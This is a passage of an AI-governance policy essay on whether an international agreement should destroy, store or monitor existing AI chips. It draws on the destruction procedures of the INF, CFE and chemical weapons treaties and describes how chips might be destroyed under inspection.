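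Hidden chips can also be used to run models that have already been trained. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that about 1,800 of its H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, had produced 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a day, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. Users received a little over 20 tokens a second, so each chip ran about 50 copies of the model at once. At the same rate, 16 chips would run about 800 copies day and night, 10,000 chips about 500,000, and 100,000 chips about 5 million.

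These numbers are rough. A copy working on long tasks has to read a lot as well as write, and two servers alone are less efficient than DeepSeek's large system, so 16 chips might run only a few hundred copies. Even a few hundred copies would do a lot of work if the model is good.

The draft mostly ignores inference, because Scher and colleagues think that the models existing in 2025 were safe to run. They add that if someone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, or could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. The case for destroying old chips would then be much stronger, because a state could keep a copy of such a model on a few portable drives, where no inspector would find it, and the number of chips it held would determine how many copies it could run.

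### How much breakout time destruction buys

If China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as estimates of production and smuggling suggest, the whole stock could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 15 hours. If China destroyed half of its chips, the same run would take 31 hours. For the run to take a year, China could keep no more than about 3,200 H100-equivalents, so it would have to destroy 99.8% of the stock.

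Destroying part of a country's chip stock hardly changes breakout time for a single training run, so a negotiator who wants a year's warning from destruction alone has to ask for nearly all of it to be destroyed. A partial cut does reduce how many experiments the country can do at once and how many copies of a model it can run, and these may matter more for the pace of AI development.

Destroying nearly all chips would not be enough if the factories survived. Huawei produced roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, so a country with that capacity could replace 100,000 in under three months. Scher and colleagues concede that a weak point of their own plan is that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short. They add that if the parties decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

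Koopmanschap and Barten would keep the chips despite the risk that a state could seize them, to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce would stop such a state. Their optimism seems better founded for verification than for enforcement. Cameras and inspectors would reveal at once that a state had seized its own monitored data centres. The other parties would then have days or weeks to agree on a response, far less than the years the United States took to respond to the 9M729 missile. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse what would happen after detection.

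Storing sealed chips in a third country is an option between destroying chips and keeping them. A state that left the agreement would have to recover its chips or build new ones. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal for this reason. However, a government would have to trust the host to return hardware worth billions of dollars.

### Whether new production makes old chips irrelevant

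The standard objection to rounding up old chips is that factories will soon make so many new ones that the old stock won't matter. Projected sales support the premise about new production. The table below starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and continues the roughly 2.5-fold growth in yearly sales that Epoch has measured since 2024.

| End of year | World stock, millions of H100-equivalents | Share made by the end of 2025 | Share that 1 million hidden would be |
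|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 100% | 5% |
| 2026 | 45 | 45% | 2.2% |
| 2027 | 108 | 19% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 264 | 8% | 0.4% |

Growth may slow before then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends past trends to June 2030 and projects a leading machine with 2 million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. It describes the chips and the money as plausible but the power as harder to find. On the same trend, each chip would do the work of about ten H100s, so that one machine would match the combined computing power of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

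Scher and colleagues reply that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever share of the total they make up. A thousand hidden H100s can complete a banned run in 12 days whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 264 million.

Which side is right depends on what the agreement lets people do with the new chips. If it only requires monitoring and companies can keep training larger models, a secret project with a million old chips would fall further behind every year, and the old stock would matter less. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP on any chip, so lawful training runs would stop growing and a secret project would not fall behind in this way. The proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre are between these two cases because they ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A state would need to run 100,000 hidden H100s for about four months to exceed that limit.

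Ageing does not help much with hidden chips. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, almost all would last for decades. If every chip fault in Meta's Llama 3 run had been fatal, the rate would have been 9% a year, and even then half the chips would still work after seven years. Companies usually retire chips sooner because newer ones use less electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, so a five-year-old chip uses about four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. But running 10,000 H100s for 116 days takes about 28 gigawatt-hours, or roughly $2 million of electricity, and a government with a secret programme wouldn't retire its chips to save that much.

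Better algorithms make old chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Today, 10,000 H100s can train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 116 days. If the trend continues, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 1,100 chips after two years, 370 after three and 14 after six. The draft does not require anyone to register as few as 14 chips.

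That is why the draft also bans much AI research. In his 2026 paper on research bans, Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed proportionally, cutting the requirement by a factor of three would take ten years at the 10% level. He also cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Inspectors would probably miss research on that scale, so progress might be faster than his guess implies.

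The objection does succeed against destroying old chips while doing nothing about new ones. If the parties had destroyed every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025 but let production continue, chip makers would have replaced them in about ten months at 2026 rates. A buy-back or a round of destruction therefore needs a cap on production, or at least tracking of everything the factories make. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production caps, the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Waiting also adds to the work, since a count at the end of 2026 has to cover more than twice as much computing power as one a year earlier.

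### Those who would destroy more, and those who doubt any of it

Some writers on AI policy favour a deal in which the United States and China each destroy an agreed fraction of their chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability, mainly because destruction is easy to check. An inspector can see that a chip is in pieces, but methods for proving that a running chip isn't being used to improve a model are still in development. These writers generally accept that a well-run monitoring agreement would be better, because the surviving chips could be used for safety research and commercial work. They would settle for destruction, a cruder deal, because two distrustful governments might manage it.

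Others would also dismantle the supply chain, including the advanced factories and lithography machines. They trust governments much more to control physical objects than to control progress in algorithms. They expect rules on algorithms to be a mess, to slow AI by a factor of two at most, and to favour whoever is most willing to skirt them.

Nuclear arms control is a poor guide to the economic cost of destroying chips, because a warhead beyond what a country needs for deterrence adds nothing to its economy, while a five-year-old A100 can still run a hospital's software. Destruction also makes cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips gains little while other countries have tens of millions under monitoring, because those countries could overtake it if they had to. If they have destroyed their chips, the same 100,000 might be the most powerful AI hardware in the world,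 and nobody could catch up for years. Supporters of destruction reply that a government frightened enough of AI to scrap its chip industry would probably not want a secret project. That may be true of the leaders who sign an agreement, but it is less likely to be true of their successors.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different kind of deal between the American and Chinese governments. In its scenario, which the group presents as advice and not as a forecast, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a critical reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan makes all computing visible to both governments and lets each destroy the other's chips if it accepts losing its own. The threat of destruction then protects the agreement, and old chips can stay in service as long as the other government can still destroy them. The reply criticizes the plan as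 only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would still need a way to decide what the chips may be used for.

Critics also disagree about why controls on chips would fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the treaty proposals it surveys, including Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global pause button, depend on technology that is not ready, such as on-chip meters and proofs of training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the technology the smaller problem and doubts that chip makers and leading AI nations would agree to build verification into their chips. Both may be right about different chips, because a company could add controls to next year's design fairly easily but would have great difficulty adding them to the millions of chips already sold. Destroying a chip requires no new device, but it demands more of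 governments than any other option.

The parties to a treaty could destroy some chips and store or keep others. Scher and colleagues point out that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. Inspectors could monitor those facilities, and the parties could destroy or trade in the chips that take the most effort to monitor relative to their computing power. In the example of a state with 100,000 chips of four types, the 40,000 A100s make up 40% of the chips inspectors must count but only 21% of the arithmetic capacity. Destroying them would save a good deal of inspection work, though the state would lose 31% of its memory bandwidth.

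### Older fleets and unequal cuts

Any common rule for cuts favours some countries over others. The commentary *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's. Suppose America holds 15 million H100-equivalents and China holds 1.5 million.

| Rule | United States keeps | China keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each destroys half | 7.5 million | 750,000 | 10 to 1 |
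| Each destroys 1 million | 14 million | 500,000 | 28 to 1 |
| Each may keep 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 |

The United States would refuse the last rule, and China would refuse the middle one. Halving both stocks keeps the ratio between them, so it looks fair to the country that is ahead but may look like permanent inferiority to the country that is behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for scrapping warships, fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

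A rule based on a chip's age would add another inequality. If a treaty required the parties to destroy all A100s and Ascend 910Bs, the state in the four-chip example would lose 60% of its chips and a third of its arithmetic capacity, while a state with only H100s and newer chips would lose nothing. The rule would fall hardest on states that bought late, bought second-hand or depended on domestic makers. China is partly in this position because American export rules have kept the best chips from it, and it would surely point this out.

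Trade-ins could soften the burden, but the two sides might not trust the replacement chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. Beijing would be even less likely to give up working chips for American ones with built-in controls. It would probably insist on Chinese-made replacements, whose controls Washington would doubt.

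Smaller countries may lack both the money for new chips and the engineers to inspect them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks and dedicated funds could pay for chips with built-in controls in public services such as health and agriculture. Countries could also pool their expertise in regional consortia, like the bodies that hand out internet addresses. The proposal is for introducing new chips, but a fund that paid for them could also require the old ones in return.

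### Paying the owners

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, replacing the world's end-of-2025 stock of AI chips would cost roughly $630 billion. Buying the whole stock would cost less, because newer chips provide the same computing power for less money and used chips sell at a discount, but it would probably still cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In his talk, Scher compared this with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The market for those gases was about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. He guessed that the AI chip industry was about thirty times larger than the gas market. But a company's stock market value is different from its annual sales. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, or about 13 times the gas market, and the company has grown quickly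 since.

The options differ a lot in what a government would owe chip owners. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take chips under the Fifth Amendment, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The government would probably have to pay the market price for any chips it took away or destroyed. If it left the chips with their owner and banned large training runs, a court might well decide that it owed nothing, because American courts often treat limits on use as ordinary regulation. Monitoring may therefore cost the US Treasury far less than destruction, even where the owner loses a large part of the chips' value.

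A government could buy chips, working or broken, or offer owners cheap electricity to keep theirs in a monitored building, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Buying broken chips stops anyone from repairing them for use elsewhere. These offers are mainly for owners of small clusters, since payment may persuade people whom inspectors would struggle to find.

A government buying old chips has to set the price carefully. If it pays much less than the market price, owners will sell to someone outside the agreement. If it pays more, traders will bring in old chips from abroad to sell, which would be expensive but might suit a treaty meant to gather up chips everywhere. The government would also have to buy smuggled chips without asking where they came from, because their owners won't otherwise come forward. The United States might dislike people profiting from breaking its export rules, but the Chinese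 government would presumably be paying for the chips in China.

The Montreal Protocol's fund is a precedent for payments between states. Richer countries have paid about $4 billion through it since 1991 to help developing countries give up chemicals banned under the treaty. A chip fund would have to be far larger, and the United States and China are the obvious contributors. The American share would be hard to get through Congress if any of it went to Chinese companies.

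Timing also affects the cost of compensating owners. Once owners hear that governments are discussing a ban, they will expect the resale price to fall and may ship their chips to a country that is unlikely to join the ban. A government could remove much of that incentive by promising early to pay what the chips were worth before the talks became public.

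## How missiles, tanks and chemical weapons were destroyed under inspection

If the parties decide to destroy some of their chips, they will need a procedure that convinces a distrustful inspector that the chips have been permanently destroyed. The INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention all set out such procedures for weapons. Under these treaties, states destroyed about 2,700 missiles, 50,000 tanks and other heavy weapons, and more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

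### Destroying a missile

The INF Treaty gave each side 18 months from June 1988 to destroy its missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and three years to destroy those with longer ranges. Neither side could destroy anything unless inspectors from the other were there to record it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*. The rules for the work are in a separate protocol, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987). Each round of destruction followed the same steps:

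1. The owner gave 30 days' notice, named the site and its coordinates, and estimated when the work would start and finish.
2. The other side gave 72 hours' notice before its team entered the country. Escorts took the inspectors to the site, and they stayed until the work was done.
3. Immediately before the work began, an inspector confirmed the type and number of items and wrote them down. If a missile was in its launch canister, the tube that carries and fires it, the inspector could ask to look inside.
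4. The owner's crew destroyed the items by an agreed method while the inspectors watched.
5. The inspectors' team leader and an official of the owner state signed a record of the types and numbers destroyed.

*The INF Treaty*, an account by Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, describes the destruction of an SS-20, the Soviet missile that worried NATO most. The crew opened both ends of the canister, and the inspectors took measurements to confirm that the missile inside was an SS-20. The inspectors then moved back to a safe distance and the crew blew the missile up. The protocol required the inspectors to return and check that nothing was left, although Lajoie says the result was obvious from a distance.

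Inspectors had to identify each missile while it was still whole, because nobody can reliably tell from burnt fragments which missile they came from.

To do so, they compared it with dimensions and photographs that the two sides had exchanged, which did not always match. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found that some American training missiles differed from others of the same type, and that several launch canisters were 20 inches shorter than in the official photographs. They asked why, and an American officer quoted by Harahan says the discussion of the training missiles took about an hour. He inferred from the questions that the inspectors were worried the United States had more models than it had declared. The inspectors noted the differences in their report without calling them possible violations. Chip inspectors should expect many such differences, since server makers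 mount the same chip on boards of different shapes.

### Methods and results

The two sides used different methods for different missiles, as the histories by Harahan and FAS show.

| Missile | Owner | Number | Main method | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | blown up, except 72 launched | 12 May 1991 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | blown up | 25 July 1989 |
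| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | blown up | 27 October 1989 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | 149 | cut up | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | 6 | cut up | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 | Soviet Union | 80 | cut lengthwise | by mid-1989 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | 443 | cut lengthwise | 1 May 1991 |
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | burned, then crushed | 6 May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | burned, then crushed | 6 July 1989 |

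The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. According to Lajoie, the Soviet Union had to destroy about 6,000 items in front of inspectors, counting missiles, launchers, canisters, transport vehicles and other equipment. The United States sent 129 teams to watch, so each team saw about 47 items on average.

Both totals match the declarations of June 1988 exactly. The match is good evidence that the two sides destroyed what they had declared, but it could not reveal the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. Richter notes that the governments holding those missiles later destroyed them without INF inspection.

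Much of the protocol is meant to prevent anyone from reassembling a missile or launcher. Crews had to cut launcher parts into two roughly equal pieces "at locations that are not assembly joints", because parts separated at a joint are easy to bolt back together. By the same reasoning, removing a chip module from its server would not count as destruction.

The protocol also kept each side from gaining useful data by destroying its missiles. Burning a rocket motor is much like testing one, so an inspector checked that the motor had no measuring instruments attached and then watched it continuously until it burned out. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. It had to wait at least six hours between launches, could not use the missiles as targets for missile defence tests, and could collect only the flight data it needed for safety. The Soviet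 Union destroyed 72 SS-20s this way.

Inspectors could check less when a missile was destroyed by launching it than when it was blown up on the ground. They confirmed the missile's type beforehand and watched the launch, but the protocol gave them no right to examine the wreckage at the landing site. This hardly mattered for missiles, because the flight itself destroys them.

### What the missile treaty let its parties keep

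Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance equipment. The treaty therefore reduced the number of missiles but not warheads. The United States later rebuilt warheads from its Pershing IIs as bombs for aircraft. Both governments accepted that the other could keep its warheads because they wanted to get rid of missiles that could hit targets in Europe within minutes, and neither wanted the other's inspectors near its warheads.

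Letting owners keep the warheads reduced assurance only slightly, because a warhead without a missile can't reach its target. With chips, the loss of assurance would depend on which parts owners kept. Before letting them keep the memory from destroyed chips, an agreement's drafters would need to know how easily a factory could reuse it, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is what limits Huawei's production.

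The rules for launchers were less strict for the Soviet Union. American launchers lost their missile-lifting mechanism and had their chassis cut in two. Soviet crews also had to remove and cut the mechanism on an SS-20 launcher, but they only had to shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres behind the rear axle, which presumably left a usable heavy truck. START I used a similar method for long-range missile launchers, but also banned welding or attaching anything to lengthen the chassis again, according to the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996). The ban suggests that negotiators saw a weakness in the earlier rule.

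Each side could also put up to 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers on public display, after draining the propellant and disabling the launchers. The other side could inspect each one within 60 days. Because 15 missiles were a small share of either side's total (846 or 1,846), a mistake with them could not have changed the military balance.

Countries could keep their missile bases and convert them to other uses. Lajoie says the Soviet Union could turn an SS-20 base into one for the longer-range SS-25 if it notified the United States, and that a base in Czechoslovakia was reportedly going to become a sanatorium. American inspectors had to be able to return to these sites at short notice for thirteen years. A chip treaty would require the same kind of follow-up inspections if it removed the chips from a data centre but left the power supply and cooling in place.

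### Cutting up tanks and aircraft

The CFE Treaty required each state to get rid of equipment above its limits. Under Article VIII, each state had to complete at least 25% of its cut in each category within 16 months of the treaty taking effect, 60% within 28 months and all of it within 40 months, by November 1995. RFE/RL reports that 50,000 pieces of equipment had been destroyed by that year, though it credits this to a 1992 addendum, which was mainly about troop numbers.

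States brought the equipment to declared reduction sites. Other states could send inspectors to watch, and the host could not refuse them. These visits didn't count towards the annual quotas that limited other CFE inspections. Unlike INF crews, CFE crews could go ahead if no inspectors came, as long as the state had given notice. Before the work started, inspectors could record an item's factory serial number or put their own mark on it. They then looked for the number or mark on the remains.

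The methods are set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990). To destroy a tank by cutting, workers had to:

- remove the turret;
- weld or cut the breech, the rear part of the gun where the shell goes in;
- cut the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech;
- cut one of the two pivots on which the gun tilts;
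- cut two sections out of the ring in the hull on which the turret sits;
- cut away the parts of the hull that hold the gears driving the tracks.

Instead, a state could set off explosive charges in the gun, turret and hull, or drop a wrecking ball until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. It could also make the cuts to the gun and then crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower. A state could destroy an aircraft by cutting its fuselage into three pieces or compressing it by 30%.

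The US government's commentary on the protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, explains several of these rules. The cuts to a tank were meant to remove its firepower, mobility and armour protection. Workers had to destroy both the tube and the breech of an artillery piece because some guns have replaceable tubes, and an army could have fitted a spare to an intact breech. States could use either TNT or plastic explosive, as long as the damage met the standard. The protocol also had a general rule that nobody should be able to use or restore the equipment for military purposes, and this rule could decide cases where the detailed rules were unclear.

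A state also had to present the main parts of each item assembled as a single piece. Otherwise it could have collected a hull from one scrapyard and a turret from another, presented them as a tank it had taken apart, and kept a working one. Chip owners could try the same trick by buying broken H100s and handing them in instead of their working ones. Inspectors could stop this by checking each chip's serial number against the register and testing some chips before the crew destroys them.

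States could keep any part that the protocol did not list. They could salvage an aircraft's wings, for example, because several governments had insisted on it. This gave them spare parts for the aircraft they were allowed to keep. The limits applied to whole aircraft, so spare wings did not let anyone exceed them.

States with many weapons to destroy worried that the agreed methods would be burdensome, so they obtained the right to propose new ones. A new method counted only after the Joint Consultative Group, which included every party, had approved it. A chip treaty should probably include a similar clause, because chip designs change every year and nobody has much experience destroying chips under inspection.

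### The softer options

The CFE protocol also allowed states to convert tanks and armoured combat vehicles to civilian use, display them or use them as ground targets. It capped each option as a share of the number a state was allowed to keep. For conversion, the caps were 5.7% for tanks, with a maximum of 750, and 15% for armoured combat vehicles, with a maximum of 3,000. The negotiators evidently chose these percentages to suit Moscow. The Soviet Union could keep 13,150 tanks and 20,000 armoured combat vehicles, and 5.7% and 15% of those come to almost exactly 750 and 3,000.

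The table shows how much of its cut the Soviet Union could have made in these ways, starting from the holdings it declared in November 1990. It includes accidents because a state could also count equipment lost in them.

| Option | Cap | Soviet tanks | Soviet armoured combat vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to civilian use | 5.7% of tanks, 15% of armoured vehicles | 750 | 3,000 |
| Use as ground targets | 2.5% | 330 | 500 |
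| Put on display | 1% | 130 | 200 |
| Lose in accidents | 1.5% | 200 | 300 |
| Total | | 1,410 | 4,000 |
| Cut required | | 7,540 | 9,350 |
| Softer options as a share of the cut | | 19% | 43% |

The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and its successor states divided the limits between them, so these are the options as the treaty was written. They show that a cap that is a small share of what a state keeps can be a large share of what it has to destroy.

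Most of the options also required workers to disable the equipment. Before a tank could become a bulldozer, a fire engine or one of twelve other kinds of civilian vehicle, workers removed the turret, disabled and cut the gun, and took off the top armour over the front half of the hull. For a target tank, they disabled the gun and cut away the parts of the hull that held the track gears, but did not have to cut the gun tube or the turret ring. For a display tank, they could fill the engine compartment with concrete. However, each state could keep two items of every type in working order for museums.

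A tank converted into a vehicle such as a bulldozer kept mainly its engine, tracks and lower hull. The owner had to keep reporting the vehicle until it finished the conversion, and other states could inspect the finished vehicle but not the work itself. If the owner abandoned the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle by one of the standard methods. Inspectors therefore had to follow a converted tank for longer than a destroyed one.

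The CFE's accident clause depended more on trust. The owner had to report an accident within seven days and send evidence, such as an investigation report, within 90. If other states found the evidence ambiguous, the item still counted. The INF protocol required notice within 48 hours and let the other side inspect the site, but it set no cap. Even the CFE's 1.5% cap would be much too generous for chips, because a state allowed to keep a million H100s could falsely report 15,000 working ones as lost in fires and floods.

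### Retired but not yet scrapped

Armies also retire equipment routinely, and a tank may stand in a yard for years before anyone scraps it. Article IX of the CFE Treaty therefore let a state declare equipment decommissioned and awaiting disposal, after which it stopped counting against the state's limits. The state had to keep this equipment at no more than eight declared sites. The total could not exceed 250 items or 1% of its holdings, whichever was greater, and no more than 200 of these could be tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery.

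This is the CFE rule with the most obvious gap, because states could stop counting a decommissioned tank without cutting it up, and the tank might still work. The negotiators dealt with the risk by keeping the category small and making states list the sites so inspectors could visit them. At that size, a state that put its retired tanks back into service would have gained a few hundred at most.

A category covering 1% of a million chips would remove 10,000 from the count, so it is safer to keep counting surplus chips until an inspector certifies their destruction, as the MIRI draft requires.

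### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention required every member to destroy all its chemical weapons. Members have declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW (2023), which announced the end of the declared stocks. The United States and Russia held about 94% of the total. The stocks were held in roughly 8.7 million shells, rockets, bombs and containers, a number closer to that of AI chips in the world than to that of INF missiles.

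The Chemical Weapons Convention set deadlines, measured by weight, for destroying the most dangerous weapons. Each state had to destroy 1% of its stock by April 2000, 20% by April 2002, 45% by April 2004 and all of it by April 2007. The first target was small, but a state needed a working destruction plant to meet it, so other members would learn early if it was falling behind.

Destroying a chemical weapon means converting the poison, in an "essentially irreversible" way, into a form unsuitable for making weapons, and making the shell or rocket unusable. States could choose their own technology as long as they used a purpose-built plant and did not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Governments had previously used all three of these banned methods. The American military sank ships loaded with chemical weapons in the 1960s, and the Allies dumped captured German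 stocks in the Baltic after the Second World War, where fishermen still sometimes bring up lumps of mustard agent. Dumping harms the sea and makes inspection difficult, because nobody can easily count the weapons on the seabed or be sure they will stay there.

OPCW inspectors stayed at each plant whenever it was operating. They checked incoming weapons against the inventory of the storage site they came from, watched the process directly and on cameras, and read the plant's own instruments. They could ask for samples to confirm which chemical was inside. At American incinerators, machines typically drained the liquid from each shell into a measuring tank before burning it, so inspectors could compare its weight with the declared amount. The amounts sometimes differed because old mustard agent had partly thickened into sludge that would not drain. Workers then heated the shells to about 540°C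 for 15 minutes, after which the owner could sell the metal as scrap.

Some destruction methods needed a second stage to become irreversible. Mixing mustard agent with hot water produces mainly thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that a competent chemist can turn back into mustard agent. At the Pueblo plant in Colorado, microbes then broke down the thiodiglycol. The OPCW said it would keep monitoring Pueblo and the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky after the last weapon was destroyed, including their waste disposal.

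The convention also lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and testing protective equipment. A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, so this exemption reduces assurance more than the 15 missiles kept for display did. Members must declare these chemicals and let inspectors check the laboratories that make them.

### Missed deadlines and costs

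The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, missed the 2007 deadline by many years. Russia had no money for destruction plants in the 1990s and did not destroy the first 1% of its stockpile until 2003, three years late. The convention allowed extensions of up to five years, to April 2012, but Libya, Russia and the United States missed that deadline too. Before it passed, the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue with more detailed reports and extra visits. Nobody imposed a penalty. Russia finished in September 2017.

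The United States had the money but faced opposition from people living near the sites. Many of them feared that incinerators would release poison into the air, and in 1996 Congress ordered the army to study alternatives for Pueblo and Blue Grass. Congress had also banned the army from moving chemical weapons between states, so the army needed a separate plant at each of its nine storage sites. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock by early 2012, but Pueblo and Blue Grass together took another eleven years. It destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023, less than three months before the final deadline it had accepted, 30 September, as Israel National News reported. Some states may still hold secret stocks, as The Journal notes.

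In the mid-1980s, American officials expected to finish destroying the country's chemical weapons by 1994 for less than $2 billion. The work eventually cost about $42 billion, or about $1.5 million for each of the roughly 27,800 tonnes that the United States declared.

Chips should be much cheaper to destroy than chemical weapons because they are not poisonous and a truck can carry thousands of them to one plant. The main cost would be the value of the chips. Delays are still a concern, because the United States and Russia both wanted to finish destroying their chemical weapons and still took 16 and 10 years longer than planned. Other treaty members tolerated this because the weapons sat in sealed stores under inspection and had become nearly useless to their owners. If a state fell behind on destroying its chips and kept running them, the chips would still be useful to it and would not be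 in sealed storage.

### Identify, witness, destroy, record

All three treaties required identifying each item, letting inspectors watch, damaging it irreversibly and recording the result, but they emphasized different steps.

| Step | INF Treaty | CFE Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | type and number, by measuring | type, with serial number or inspectors' mark | chemical by sampling, amount by weight |
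| Witness | a team had to be present | inspectors could come and the host could not refuse | inspectors on site whenever the plant ran |
| Make irreversible | a set method for each type | a choice of methods with a required result | any technology except three banned ones |
| Record | both sides signed | notification to all parties, plus any inspectors' report | running total of tonnes, published by the OPCW |

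None of these identification rules linked each item to its own entry in the register for its whole life. Inspectors at an INF site could confirm that a missile was an SS-20 without knowing which one. START I gave each mobile long-range missile a unique identifier, which inspectors read just before the crew destroyed it. Chips already have serial numbers, so a treaty body could cross each one off the register by number and would notice if anyone submitted the same number twice. It would still need the test for replicas, because a forger can copy a serial number.

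START I also defined when an item stopped counting. A missile silo counted as containing a missile until the crew had removed the door and destroyed the upper part of the silo to a set depth. The silo then had to stay open to view for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph it. The equivalent for chips would be keeping the broken boards for an agreed period, which would take little space.

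The Chemical Weapons Convention's practice of stationing inspectors at destruction plants probably fits chips best. Visiting teams suited the INF Treaty, whose inspectors watched a few dozen items at a time. Destroying millions of chips would be steady factory work, and keeping inspectors at a few plants would be simpler than sending a team for every batch. The convention makes the owner pay for both the destruction and the inspectors unless the members decide otherwise. This gives the owner a reason to work quickly, because every extra month adds to the bill. But it can also stop a poor state from starting, as it did Russia, which needed over a billion dollars in American help to build a plant for its nerve gas shells.

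The treaties also had to keep either side from gaining an advantage during the destruction. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the Pershing II only one, so limiting both sides to the same number of missiles would have favoured the Soviet Union. From the 29th month of the INF Treaty, each side could therefore keep only enough deployed launchers for 171 warheads, which limited the Soviet Union to 57 SS-20s.

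The CFE and chemical treaties instead required countries to complete set percentages of their destruction by fixed dates. In the earlier example, the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents, China has 1.5 million, and each destroys half. The American lead, initially 10 to 1, would fall to 5 to 1 if the United States finished before China started, and rise to 20 to 1 if China finished before the United States started. If both followed the CFE's stages of 25%, 60% and 100%, and neither did more than the next deadline required, the ratio would stay between about 7 to 1 and 14 to 1. More frequent deadlines would narrow the range further, but inspectors would have to certify a total at each one.

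## Destroying an AI chip beyond repair

The INF and CFE protocols specified exactly where crews had to cut missiles and tanks, because their drafters knew which parts made those weapons work. A chip agreement's drafters would need to know which parts of an AI chip a workshop can reuse, and how small the pieces must be to prevent reuse.

### What a module contains

The server version of the H100 is a circuit board, called a module, with power circuits, connectors and, in the middle, the package. The package holds the processor die, an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. Each stack is about 10 by 11 millimetres and made of thin memory dies bonded on top of one another. A sheet of silicon called an interposer links the stacks to the processor through thousands of tiny joints. In a server, eight modules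 plug into a larger board with four switch chips, which let the modules exchange data much faster than over an ordinary network.

| Part | Value if someone salvages it |
|---|---|
| Intact package on a broken board | close to that of a working chip, once a workshop moves it to a new board |
| Memory stacks | up to about $4,000 each for a recent type |
| Processor die alone | little, unless a factory can package it again |
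| Switch chips and network cards | useful to anyone building a cluster |
| Module board, power circuits, heat sink | spare parts for repairing other modules |
| The server's ordinary processors, memory and power supplies | normal resale value |

Partial damage is weak evidence that a chip is unusable. Nvidia switches off 12 of the 144 computing blocks on each of these processors so it can sell dies with a few defects, and it uses only five of the six memory positions in the package. Someone with the right firmware might still be able to use a chip that had lost a memory stack.

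### Broken chips that go back to work

Small companies in China repair Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell there. About a dozen offered this service in 2025, mostly for H100s and A100s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. One repaired up to 500 chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 chips a month. The companies tested software, replaced fans and other broken parts, and fixed faults in circuit boards and memory.

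The larger company charged between $1,400 and $2,800 per repair, less than a tenth of the price of a new H100. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces faulty chips under warranty, so owners there need such workshops less. They would need them more if an agreement capped production, because repairing broken chips would then be one of the few ways to add capacity.

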